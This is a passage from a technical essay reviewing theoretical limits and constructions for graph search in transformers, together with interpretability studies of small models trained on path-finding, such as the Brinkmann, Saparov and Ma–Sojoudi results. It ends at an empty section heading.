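The limit comes from comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates in which the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A few layers of these gates can add up a long list of numbers, and attention consists largely of adding up weighted values. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved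 that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the result to transformers whose width grows polynomially with the input's length.

Reachability probably lies outside TC⁰. A program can look for a path through a graph by guessing where to go at each node, storing only the current node and a step counter. If a path exists, some sequence of guesses finds it. The class NL contains the problems that a program can solve in this way, with lucky guesses and memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The class L is the same without the guesses. One can rewrite any problem in NL as reachability in a directed graph whose nodes are the program's possible states. A TC⁰ circuit for reachability would therefore solve everything in NL, and several classes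 that researchers believe to be different would be the same.

The limit assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NL, which no one has proved. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) omits this assumption when it states that the circuit simulation implies that constant-depth transformers cannot solve graph connectivity.

The condition needs checking because AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two of the results: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a minimum time for solving certain logic problems, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Neither decides whether TC⁰ equals NL. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists a more closely related result,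 a proof from OpenAI that L = RL = BPL, meaning that random choices give a program with logarithmic memory no extra power. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) adds that OpenAI later posted a version for the proof checker Lean. This proof does not settle whether L or TC⁰ equals NL either, because a randomized program has to succeed with reasonable probability, whereas an NL program succeeds if even one sequence of guesses in a billion would work.

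The assumption behind the limit has not been refuted, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to keep stating the assumption. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after that refutation and rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

### What a little more depth adds

The limit is about a fixed number of layers and graphs of any size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that it disappears if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Their construction repeats a block of layers, and each repetition doubles the length of the paths it has found. Let Bₗ(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j. At the start, B₀(i, j) is true if i and j are the same node or an edge joins them. After that,

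Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are true

In a corridor A→B→C→D→E, the first round joins A→B and B→C into a path from A to C, and C→D and D→E into a path from C to E. The second round joins these two paths into one from A to E. Two rounds cover four edges, three cover eight and ten cover 1,024.

Each round takes two layers. The first checks, for each triple of nodes (i, k, j), whether paths exist from i to k and from k to j, and the second checks, for each pair (i, j), whether any k connects them. Including setup and reading the answer, a graph with n nodes requires 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. A 32-layer model can therefore run seven rounds and handle 128 nodes, while an 80-layer model can run 31 rounds and handle about 2.1 billion, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded.

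However, the construction also needs a blank token for every triple of nodes, which means about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion nodes. Input length therefore becomes a problem long before the number of layers does. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) likewise proves that transformers of logarithmic depth can determine whether a graph is connected, with a width that is only a small polynomial in the graph's size. It contrasts them with graph neural networks, which pass messages only along a graph's edges and need far more layers, a number that grows polynomially with the graph's size. A transformer can attend to any position, so in the corridor, A can read the information about E stored at C without it first passing through B.

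Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, since Merrill and Sabharwal's extended simulation implies that a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need a width growing faster than any polynomial to compute anything outside TC⁰. A short chain of thought isn't enough either. A fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n tokens before answering stays in TC⁰, because there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel, keep the one the transformer would have written, and read off the answer. Longer chains do help. With one token per move, a fixed-depth transformer can perform depth-first search, which visits nodes one at a time, backs out of dead ends, and takes at most 2n − 2 moves on n nodes.

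Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained models use depth this efficiently. They trained models to keep a running product of permutations of five objects, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 items. For each depth, they found the longest sequence on which the best model stayed at least 95% accurate. Handling n items took about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers, so 6 layers were enough for about 23 items and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven items. The trained models therefore needed about 4.8 more layers each time the length doubled, close to the four required by the theoretical construction for standard transformers. But each step in this task follows from the one before, with no branches to explore. The experiment therefore supports the claim about depth but gives little evidence about whether transformers learn to explore graphs,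 although small transformers trained on path-finding appear to merge paths in a similar way.

Unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, even logarithmic depth is not enough for problems such as deciding whether a set of Horn clauses can be satisfied. Horn clauses are rules of the form "if these premises all hold, so does this conclusion". A step in a proof may need several earlier results at once, whereas a step along a path in a graph needs only one known node. Some kinds of reasoning are therefore harder than path-finding, and a positive result about graphs may not extend to them.

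### Depth-first search with two layers

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search in detail and provide Lean proofs of all their theoretical results. In their setting, the prompt lists a graph's edges one by one, followed by the target and the start, and the model then writes one node per token. At each step, the rule is:

1. If the current node has a child (a node that one of its edges leads to) that the search has not visited, move to such a child.
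2. Otherwise, go back to the parent, the node from which the search first entered the current one.
3. Stop on reaching the target, or on returning to the start with none of its children left to try.

A one-layer transformer has to be large even to find a child of the current node. Ma and Sojoudi consider an easy case, in which the current node has exactly one outgoing edge and the model only has to name the node that edge leads to. They measure a layer's size as heads × width × precision, where width is the length of the vectors and precision is the number of bits per number. This product is roughly the number of bits an attention layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs with N nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N².

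The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice has M secret bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain on the order of M bits. Ma and Sojoudi build a graph with M edges in which Alice's bits determine where the edges end and Bob's choice determines which edge starts at the current node. In a single layer, each token's contribution to the final position depends only on that token and the query, so Alice can add up the contributions of the tokens that name the edges' ends and send Bob the totals, which take about width × precision bits per head. Bob adds the remaining contributions, computes the network's answer and learns the secret bit. A network that always answers correctly must therefore have size at least of order M, which can be of order N².

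Two layers avoid the problem. The first copies the preceding token's node into every position, as the lower head of an induction circuit does, so the position of each edge's end node also holds its start node. In the second layer, a forward head finds the edges that start at the current node and gives their end nodes a high score, but subtracts at least as much for nodes already in the written trace. A backtracking head finds the moves into and out of the current node. It adds a lower score to a node each time the search arrived from it and subtracts the same score each time the search left for it, so completed detours cancel and only the parent keeps its score. The resulting size is of order N log N. For 1,000 nodes, N² is a million and N log₂ N is about 10,000, before constant factors.

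In the following example, the edges are S→A, S→B, A→C, C→A and B→D, the search starts at S, and the target is D. An unvisited child scores 2 and the parent scores 1.

| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A: 2, B: 2 | none | A (B would also be valid) |
| S A | C: 2 | S: 1 | C |
| S A C | A: 0, already visited | A: 1 | A |
| S A C A | C: 0, already visited | S: 1 | S |
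| S A C A S | B: 2; A: 0, already visited | none | B |
| S A C A S B | D: 2 | S: 1 | D, the target |

The written trace is the only record of which nodes the search has visited. Each forward pass uses the trace to compute one move and examines nothing beyond the next node, so the search takes many passes in sequence. The model checks only whether a node is new and does not compare children to find the more promising one.

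The comparison between one and two layers is also narrow. It doesn't show a difference in parameters or running time, because both versions can have matrices with about N² entries and a dense graph takes about N² tokens to write down. Its direct relevance to large language models is limited, since they all have more than one layer. The lower bound is mainly useful for explaining why the mechanism has to link the two ends of an edge before it can look anything up.

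### Looking further ahead within one pass

With more layers, the same model can check what lies beyond each child before it moves. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k of at least 3, some k-layer transformer can look ahead with a horizon of

L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

At every step, it selects an unvisited child from which the target is at most L − 1 edges away. If there is none, it follows the ordinary rule.

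The construction gives every edge u→v in the prompt two reachable sets, one for u and one for v. Of the k layers, the first copies the end nodes and the target, and the second fills each set with the nodes one edge away. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance the sets cover, and the last layer tests which children have the target in their set.

In the path a→b→c→d→e, the set for a contains b after the second layer, and the set for b contains c. In the next layer, the position that holds a's set attends to the edges starting at any node in that set and adds their reachable sets, so a's set gains c, which is two edges from a. In the same layer, c's set gains e. One layer later, the position that holds a's set adds c's set and gains e, which is four edges from a. The reach doubles with each layer because the sets being added have grown as much as the set they are added to.

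| Layers | Doubling layers | Reach beyond each child | Horizon | Horizon if reach grew by one edge per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 33 | 7 |
| 12 | 9 | 512 | 513 | 11 |

This is search within a single forward pass. The network represents several child nodes, follows the paths from all of them in parallel, tests which ones lead to the target, and chooses one that does. The search is wide and shallow, so it fits within the limit on serial steps.

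The construction is far from what a language model could run. It uses attention without a causal mask, so the position of an edge listed early in the prompt can attend to edges listed later, which a decoder's mask prevents. It also stores reachable sets as counts, which multiply from layer to layer because the intermediate layers never reduce them to yes or no. Ma and Sojoudi describe the required precision as logarithmic in N, but the constant depends on k. For 12 layers and 1,000 nodes, the proof's bound is about 10,700 bits per number, while language models usually use 16 or fewer. Feed-forward layers might be able to reduce the counts along the way, but this proof does not use them for that.

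The test also doesn't distinguish children by their distance from the target. Suppose u leads to both v and the target, and v also leads to the target. With a horizon of 2, both children pass, and if v comes first in the fixed order, the model takes two moves instead of one. Ma and Sojoudi analyse a stronger policy that always picks the child closest to the target. In the worst case with 1,000 reachable nodes, the shortest route would take 0.2% as many moves as that policy at a horizon of 3, 1.7% at 33 and 35% at 513. They do not show that a transformer can carry out this policy.

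### What the training proof assumes

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training by gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can produce the two-layer version. The trained model performs depth-first search on every directed graph with N nodes, including shapes absent from its training data, and its error shrinks towards zero as training continues.

All the training data comes from a single graph shape, in which a short chain leads to a hub and the hub leads to K dead ends. The target is an isolated node, so the search can never succeed. In the example the model imitates, the search tries each dead end in turn, returning to the hub every time, and then leaves the hub the way it came. The loss averages over every possible relabelling of the nodes, so node names carry no information. This symmetry reduces four N × N matrices to eight numbers, few enough to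 track throughout training in the proof.

Much of the algorithm is also in place before training starts. The first layer stays fixed, as do the parts of the second layer that determine what each head adds and subtracts, so training only sets which tokens the heads match. The starting weights must be small and slightly uneven, because the backtracking head may never activate if all their entries are equal.

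In an experiment with 16 nodes and 8 dead ends, Ma and Sojoudi tested the model on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. The model got most of them right early in training. It took much longer to learn the last ones, which involved nodes with an edge back to their parent, where both heads give the parent some score. Generalizing from one shape to all graphs is a strong result for such narrow data, but it applies only to ordinary depth-first search by a two-layer model. No similar theorem shows that training finds the deeper networks that look ahead.

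### Learning to backtrack from rewards

The model in that proof imitates a correct search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, show that a transformer can also learn to backtrack without examples. Their agent explores a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none. It sees only its current node and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move to the parent or any child, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

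Yang and colleagues call the model two-layer, but their formula has one layer of attention with two heads. The first head retrieves the actions the agent has already taken from the current node and lowers their scores. The second reads the current label and raises the score of "up" at a wrong leaf or lowers it at an internal node. The table shows how the heads combine for k = 3, with made-up strengths of 60 for the first and 6 for the second.

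| Situation | Each child already tried | Each untried child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal node, nothing tried | – | 2 | −6 |
| Internal node, one child tried | −58 | 2 | −6 |
| Internal node, all three tried | −18 | – | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | – | −2 | 6 |

Attention averages over the tried children, so the penalty on each one falls from 60 to 20 as their number rises. When all three children have failed, the penalty must still outweigh the bias against going back up. If it does, the agent picks at random among untried children and goes back up only after trying them all, which is randomized depth-first search.

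The proof follows training in two stages, starting with all trainable weights at zero. In the first stage, the trees have one level below the root, and the agent learns to go back up from wrong leaves and not to repeat itself. It never has to leave an exhausted internal node, because one of the root's children is always the goal. On deeper trees, it therefore succeeds only if it chooses the right branch at every level but the last, which has a chance of about 1 in 27 with three children per node and four levels. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues use trees with two levels and freeze all the weights except those that penalize repeated actions. Training strengthens this penalty until the agent also backs out of exhausted nodes. It then finds the goal with probability close to 1 in trees of any depth up to a limit set in advance.

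The agent learns depth-first search from rewards alone, without demonstrations, but in an environment where no other method succeeds every time. An episode ends in failure if the agent repeats an action at the same node. Once the agent leaves a branch, it cannot return, so if it leaves early, it can never explore the rest of that branch.

Yang and colleagues also consider trees in which some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal. If later rewards count for slightly less, the best policy tries the likelier branches first. The same two heads can implement this policy with a fixed preference for each branch, so a learned heuristic guides the search instead of replacing it. For this setting, Yang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and that the policy is optimal, but the evidence that training finds the policy comes from simulations.

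### The distance to trained language models

The negative results apply to language models more directly than the positive ones do. If reachability lies outside TC⁰, training cannot enable a transformer with a fixed number of layers to solve it in a single pass for graphs of every size. This limit concerns the worst case and graphs of unlimited size, so a model could still handle every graph people actually give it.

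The positive results depend on simplifications that don't hold in real models. Merrill and Sabharwal's attention divides its weight equally among the best matches, and the second layer of Ma and Sojoudi's network drops softmax. In both learnability proofs, the choice of trainable weights already reflects the intended algorithm. Ma and Sojoudi also reserve separate dimensions for every node, so their network's width has to grow with the number of nodes. A language model, by contrast, has to fit all its concepts into a residual stream of fixed width.

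The proofs' reliance on curated data may be a larger gap. Each learnability proof uses examples whose symmetry removes every shortcut, whereas ordinary text offers many. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also reports that transformers provably learn the connectivity algorithm only from suitable data.

Finally, the graphs in these proofs are symbolic. Every edge appears in the prompt or becomes visible when the agent moves, each node has one name, and a move is either allowed or not. A language model that plans a journey or a proof has to recall many of the possible steps from its weights, recognise different descriptions of the same situation, and evaluate steps that are likely but not certain to work. Ma and Sojoudi acknowledge that large trained models appear to search approximately, using heuristics, while their own construction is exact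 and has a fixed horizon.

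## Small transformers trained to find paths

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on path-finding and then reverse-engineer them to find out which weights training produces, since proofs establish only which weights could carry out a search. Because they generate the graphs themselves, they know every correct answer and control which shortcuts the data contains. They can also compare the network with textbook algorithms. A model with a few layers and one attention head per layer is small enough to examine almost completely.

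Training small transformers to find paths creates very favourable conditions for learning search. A model that learns to search under these conditions shows that ordinary training can produce a search algorithm, but it is weak evidence about language models. Failures seem more informative because the conditions are so favourable, although some were caused by details of the training set-up.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

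Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, 2024) trained a decoder on binary trees with 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the tree's edges, then the goal, then the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children), and the model must write the path to it from the root, one node per token. The model has six layers with one attention head each, vectors of 128 numbers, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees with labelled nodes, so the model could not have reached this score by memorising trees.

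At the root, the trained model has one forward pass to pick the child that leads to the goal. It uses backward chaining, which means it starts at the goal and climbs the tree one level per layer, rather than following each child's branch down until it finds the goal.

The first layer's attention head copies the start node of each edge into the position of the end node, so that one position holds both. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with a linear probe for the whole edge at the end node's position. The probe's F1 score, which is 1 when it finds every true case and raises no false alarms, rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. The same head also copies the goal into the final position, where the model makes its prediction. In the following layers, each "deduction head" finds the edge that ends at the topmost node reached so far and copies that edge's start node to the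 final position.

One example is a tree with root R, goal G and the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, A→D, B→E, B→F, D→G and D→H.

| Layer | Added at the final position | Chain held there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, copied from the task description | G |
| 2 | D, because D→G ends at G | D→G |
| 3 | A, because A→D ends at D | A→D→G |
| 4 | R, because R→A ends at A | R→A→D→G |

The chain has reached the root, and the node just below the root is A, so the model writes A. In the next pass, the model climbs from G again, but only as far as A, and writes D. If the chain is complete before the last layer, the remaining heads stop acting as deduction heads.

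To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. They swapped outputs in this way and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

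Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the model with swapped outputs, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. A share of 1 means the swaps did not raise the loss, and the share was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. Swapping gives stronger evidence than an ablation would, because it tests what the head's output represents as well as whether the model depends on it.

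### Paths longer than the stack

After the first layer, only five layers remain for climbing, so the climb from the goal can't reach the current node if they are more than five edges apart. For these more distant goals, the model also uses token positions that have become redundant, such as punctuation or a start node that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. At each one, the model climbs from some node of the tree, in parallel with the climb from the goal.

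Suppose the seven-edge path is R→a→b→c→d→e→f→G. After four layers, the final position holds d→e→f→G. If a register token started from d, it holds a→b→c→d by then. Both chains include d, so a later layer can copy the register's chain to the final position and join the two. The joined chain runs from a to G, and a is a child of the root.

The registers' starting nodes cannot depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the edges in the prompt and the causal mask prevents the registers from attending to it. Across 1,000 trees, a register's starting node depended mostly on its position. For example, the register at position 36 usually started from node 6, unless that node was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. A probe recovered the registers' partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 of 0.93. Patching the registers with activations from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four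 edges, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that, as backward chaining predicts. Even on long paths, the registers did not fully determine the answer.

Part of the remainder came from a rule in the last two layers that favours children with children of their own. Every edge raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node, but the heads skip edges that leave the current node. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf's score can only be lowered, while the score of an inner child of the current node can only be raised. In the example tree, a model at A would score D above C, since C is a leaf. At R the rule doesn't help, because A and B both have children. The rule is a heuristic that replaces search, and it works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few branches elsewhere.

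The model represents options, in that its activations hold specific partial paths, and the causal evidence that its output depends on them is very good. The evidence for exploration is weaker. Every node in a tree has exactly one parent, so climbing from the goal to the root never requires a choice. In the example, the final position never holds any information about B, E or F. Newell and Simon did count a similar case as search, an equation solver whose tree never branches. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single layer with one head is enough to trace the path from the goal to the root if the model writes out each node, because each step is one lookup.

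The model's use of register tokens is closer to exploration. At these tokens it follows several chains at once, many of them useless for the goal, and then uses the ones that overlap with the goal's chain. This is a crude test of candidates, and it applies only to the longer paths.

Brinkmann and colleagues are also careful not to overgeneralise their result. They trained on shuffled edge lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They gave each node one token for when it starts an edge and another for when it ends one, which makes the lookups easier.

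### Graphs in which the search has to branch

A model cannot avoid choosing between branches if nodes may have several parents as well as several children. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used directed acyclic graphs of this kind in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The model receives the edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because the branch through 4 ends at 1.

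They measure difficulty by the number of steps the model must search from the start, which they call the lookahead. If P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start, the lookahead is

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

where the bars stand for length. Reaching the goal settles the question, and so does running out of wrong branches, so the smaller of the two numbers counts. In the example it is 2.

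A simple random process generates the "naive" training graphs by giving each new node one to four parents from among the earlier nodes. Nearly all of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 are extremely rare, so the training data contains hardly any problems that require a long search.

To build a "balanced" graph, Saparov and colleagues start with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and attach other branches of length L or L + 1 to the start, so that the correct branch does not stand out by its length. They then add a chain that leads into the start, because otherwise the start would be the only node without a parent. Finally, they add nodes with random links in both directions, so that counting a node's edges does not help either. Every lookahead up to the maximum is equally common.

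The main model has six layers with one head each and no causal mask. It was trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The table gives its accuracy on new graphs after three kinds of training.

| Training graphs | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
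| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

The model with naive training does very well on graphs like those it was trained on, but its accuracy drops sharply at a lookahead of 5. The rise back to about 50% at the right of the table is no better than guessing, because two branches of 20 edges and the start node take up all 41 nodes, leaving only two branches to choose between. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still handles 13 and 14, but does worse beyond that.

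### Reconstructing the computation

Saparov and colleagues developed a method that works out, for one input at a time, which attention operations produced the answer.

1. They run the network on the input and record its activations and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and then to a high value. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold, the operation counts as important.
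3. They repeat this in the earlier layers and keep the operations that affect either the answer or the attention already marked as important.
4. For each important operation, they change one node name or blank out one position in the input and check whether the match between query and key changes. This reveals which parts of the input the two token positions hold information about.
5. They link the operations into a graph from the input to the answer and drop those that they cannot trace in both directions.

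Saparov and colleagues hypothesized that the model uses an algorithm they call path merging. In this algorithm, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it within a certain number of steps. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. The reach can therefore double with every layer, as in the network that Ma and Sojoudi constructed by hand.

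In this example, the path from start 1 to goal 9 has eight edges, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, and the graph also has a dead end, 1→a→b. If every merge is as large as possible, the sets grow as follows.

| After layer | Reach in edges | Set at 1 | Set at 2 | Set at 5 | Set at a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, a | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | a, b |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3, a, b | 2 to 4 | 5 to 7 | a, b |
| 3 | 4 | 1 to 5, a, b | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 | a, b |
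| 4 | 8 | 1 to 9, a, b | 2 to 9 | 5 to 9 | a, b |

In layer 4, node 1 adds node 5's set to its own, which now includes 9. A network that followed one edge per layer would need eight layers to reach 9. The model still has to choose between nodes 2 and a, and node 1's set doesn't help because it combines both branches. Another operation must determine which child's set contains the goal. The scheme also works in reverse, with each node collecting the nodes that can reach it.

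The method identified path merging in 92% to 99% of inputs for the model trained on the full balanced distribution, depending on the lookahead, and in 0% to 5% for an untrained network. Only 69% to 86% of the trained model's merges joined the largest sets available. This is unsurprising, since six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20 and nothing in training favored larger merges. Saparov and colleagues use these smaller merges to explain why training on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize to much longer ones.

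However, the detection rates are somewhat suspect. At a lookahead of 5, the model with naive training was right 26% of the time, but the method identified path merging in 88% of inputs. At a lookahead of 19, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right 50% of the time, and the method identified path merging in 84% of inputs. The method counts an input as explained if information about every node on the correct path reaches the final position through an unbroken series of merges, whether or not the model answers correctly. These models may merge paths correctly and then fail to use the result, or the criterion may be too easy to meet. In either case, a detection rate of 95% does not mean that path merging determined 95% of the answers.

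The better argument for path merging is that the balanced model is nearly always right on graphs built to remove the obvious shortcuts, and the reconstruction identifies a mechanism that could explain this accuracy. Saparov and colleagues allow that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. Their method is poorly suited to detecting these because it discards every operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node linked to the start or goal.

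Judged by the four questions, this is still the strongest case among the path-finding studies. The network represents options as sets of reachable nodes and follows them several steps beyond the first. The hypothesis also holds that it expands dead ends, but the criterion for an explained input covers only nodes on the correct path, so the published rates don't directly measure what happens on the branches that the model rejects. The comparison between children is also more inferred than observed, since merging and copying are not tests. Changing the attention weights does change the answer, which is evidence of causal dependence. A sharper experiment would replace the set at a in the example with one that contains 9 and see whether the model then moves to a.

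### Why larger graphs remained hard

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs with different maximum sizes, up to about 50 nodes, using 14 random starts for each size and 236 million examples. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs got larger. Too few layers cannot be the reason. If the distance a model can search doubles with each layer, eight layers cover 128 edges, and a path in a 50-node graph without cycles has at most 49.

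More parameters did not solve the problem either. Among models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, tested on graphs of up to 31 nodes, the larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no visible relation to the amount of training needed to get from the plateau to a solution. Decoders with a causal mask and a more modern way of encoding positions had the same problem.

Saparov and colleagues then let the model write out its search. In one version, the input included the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the model had to name the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. Results were similar when the model alternated between selecting a visited node with an unvisited child and naming that child.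 Two-layer networks can carry out depth-first search on graphs of any given size, and they provably learn to do so with suitable data and starting weights. The difficulty must therefore come from how training proceeds from ordinary random starting weights.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the claim in Saparov and colleagues' abstract that greater scale will not lead to robust search. Their largest model is tiny by the standards of language models and learned only from graphs. They concede in their conclusion that much larger models might learn to search robustly, and suggest that a curriculum that moves from easy to hard problems might help. The proof by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this suggestion, since their agent learned on shallow trees before it could search deep ones.

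*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives one explanation of when such training fails. It uses an even simpler task, which Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in 2024 to expose a weakness of next-token prediction. Several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the one that ends at the goal. With standard training, decoders pick the right arm no more often than chance, even on a graph of nine nodes.

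The failure stems from what the model sees in training. When it learns to predict the third node of an arm, the correct second node is already in its input, so it only has to look up one edge. The same goes for every later node. The first node is the only one that requires working back from the goal, and a single token per example is too little to learn this from. Frydenlund found several changes that make the task learnable:

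- hiding some of the earlier nodes during training
- having the model rank several future nodes at once
- naming a goal partway along the arm
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain lopsided trees and testing on the original graphs

All of these give the model easier versions of the same problem, such as climbing two edges before it has to climb six. Frydenlund argues that Saparov and colleagues succeeded on similar graphs because their training data already contained a range of lengths and shapes.

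None of Frydenlund's remedies worked when the arms were numerous or long, so they did not solve the problem of scale. In one set of 80 runs, the model first had to list the first node of every arm together with the node at its end. It learned the task in only four runs. In the others, it could find and sort the first nodes but could not match them with the right ends, although matching them involves no choice. Following a long chain of edges within one pass therefore seems to cause more of the difficulty than choosing between branches. Frydenlund also found that the model could learn the task without other changes when the edges of each arm appeared in order, so the causal mask is responsible for some of the difficulty. For these reasons, Frydenlund warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

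*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* describes the role of the data more precisely. Its models receive a whole undirected graph as a table of edges and must decide which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. In the simplified transformer that the paper analyses, each node starts with the set of nodes it shares an edge with, and each layer triples the distance that this set covers. A node can attend to any node whose set overlaps with its own. If both sets extend r edges, the other node may be 2r edges away, and adding its set extends the first node's set to 3r edges. Two layers therefore cover paths of up to nine edges.

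Whether training finds this algorithm depends on how many training graphs contain distances beyond the model's range. A two-layer model trained on unrestricted random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it nearly always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the distances in them were within its range. When the training graphs contained no distance above nine, an ordinary two-layer transformer also solved the chains. Training on examples that are too hard for the model encourages guessing from crude features of the graph, while training only on examples that are too easy leaves the model unable to handle longer distances. This cannot explain the failures of the eight-layer models, which had more layers than they needed, but it is further evidence that search in small transformers depends on carefully chosen data.

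### Traces of the branches not taken

A network that searches should contain information about options it ends up rejecting. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in models they trained from scratch with the GPT-3 Small architecture. Each path-finding problem has two correct paths of equal length and a decoy. The correct paths and the decoy have no nodes in common. When a model wrote one correct path, they tested whether its activations from before the first written token also carried information about the other.

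Because of the weaknesses of probes, they instead measured mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of values. If A and B each take two values equally often and always agree, then, using base-2 logarithms, the result is one bit. If A and B are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the result are both 0.

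This formula needs variables with few possible values, but a model's activations on one prompt consist of many thousands of numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, to turn all the activations from the prompt (except those of the last layer) into one code from a fixed list. A second autoencoder did the same for paths. Counting how often the codes occur together gives the probabilities in the formula. Using only problems the model had solved, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations are no more informative about a valid alternative than about an invalid one.

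| Training | Short paths (4 nodes): ratio | Accuracy | Long paths (6 nodes): ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models keep some information about valid paths they don't take. The effect is much smaller for long paths. Within each task, the more accurate model also has the higher ratio, but this is only suggestive because there are just two models per task.

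For short paths, the models' activations from the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that this resembles working backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model does. On text from an artificial grammar, where local rules matter most, the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

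These results don't show that the models compare branches. Both correct paths have the same length, so neither is better. The relevant comparison is between the valid paths and the decoy, and a ratio above 1 may arise without that comparison. For example, a network might only mark the nodes next to the goal. These marks would carry information about both valid paths but none about the decoy, unless the decoy also has a node next to the goal. The network might then take whichever marked path came first in the prompt. A network that expanded both paths in full and tested them could produce the same ratio.

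The measurements are also purely statistical. Mutual information shows that two things vary together across many prompts, but no intervention tested whether the model uses the information it holds about the alternative. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their results answer fairly well whether the model represents options, but leave the other three questions open.

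### Exhaustive expansion and "heuristic search"

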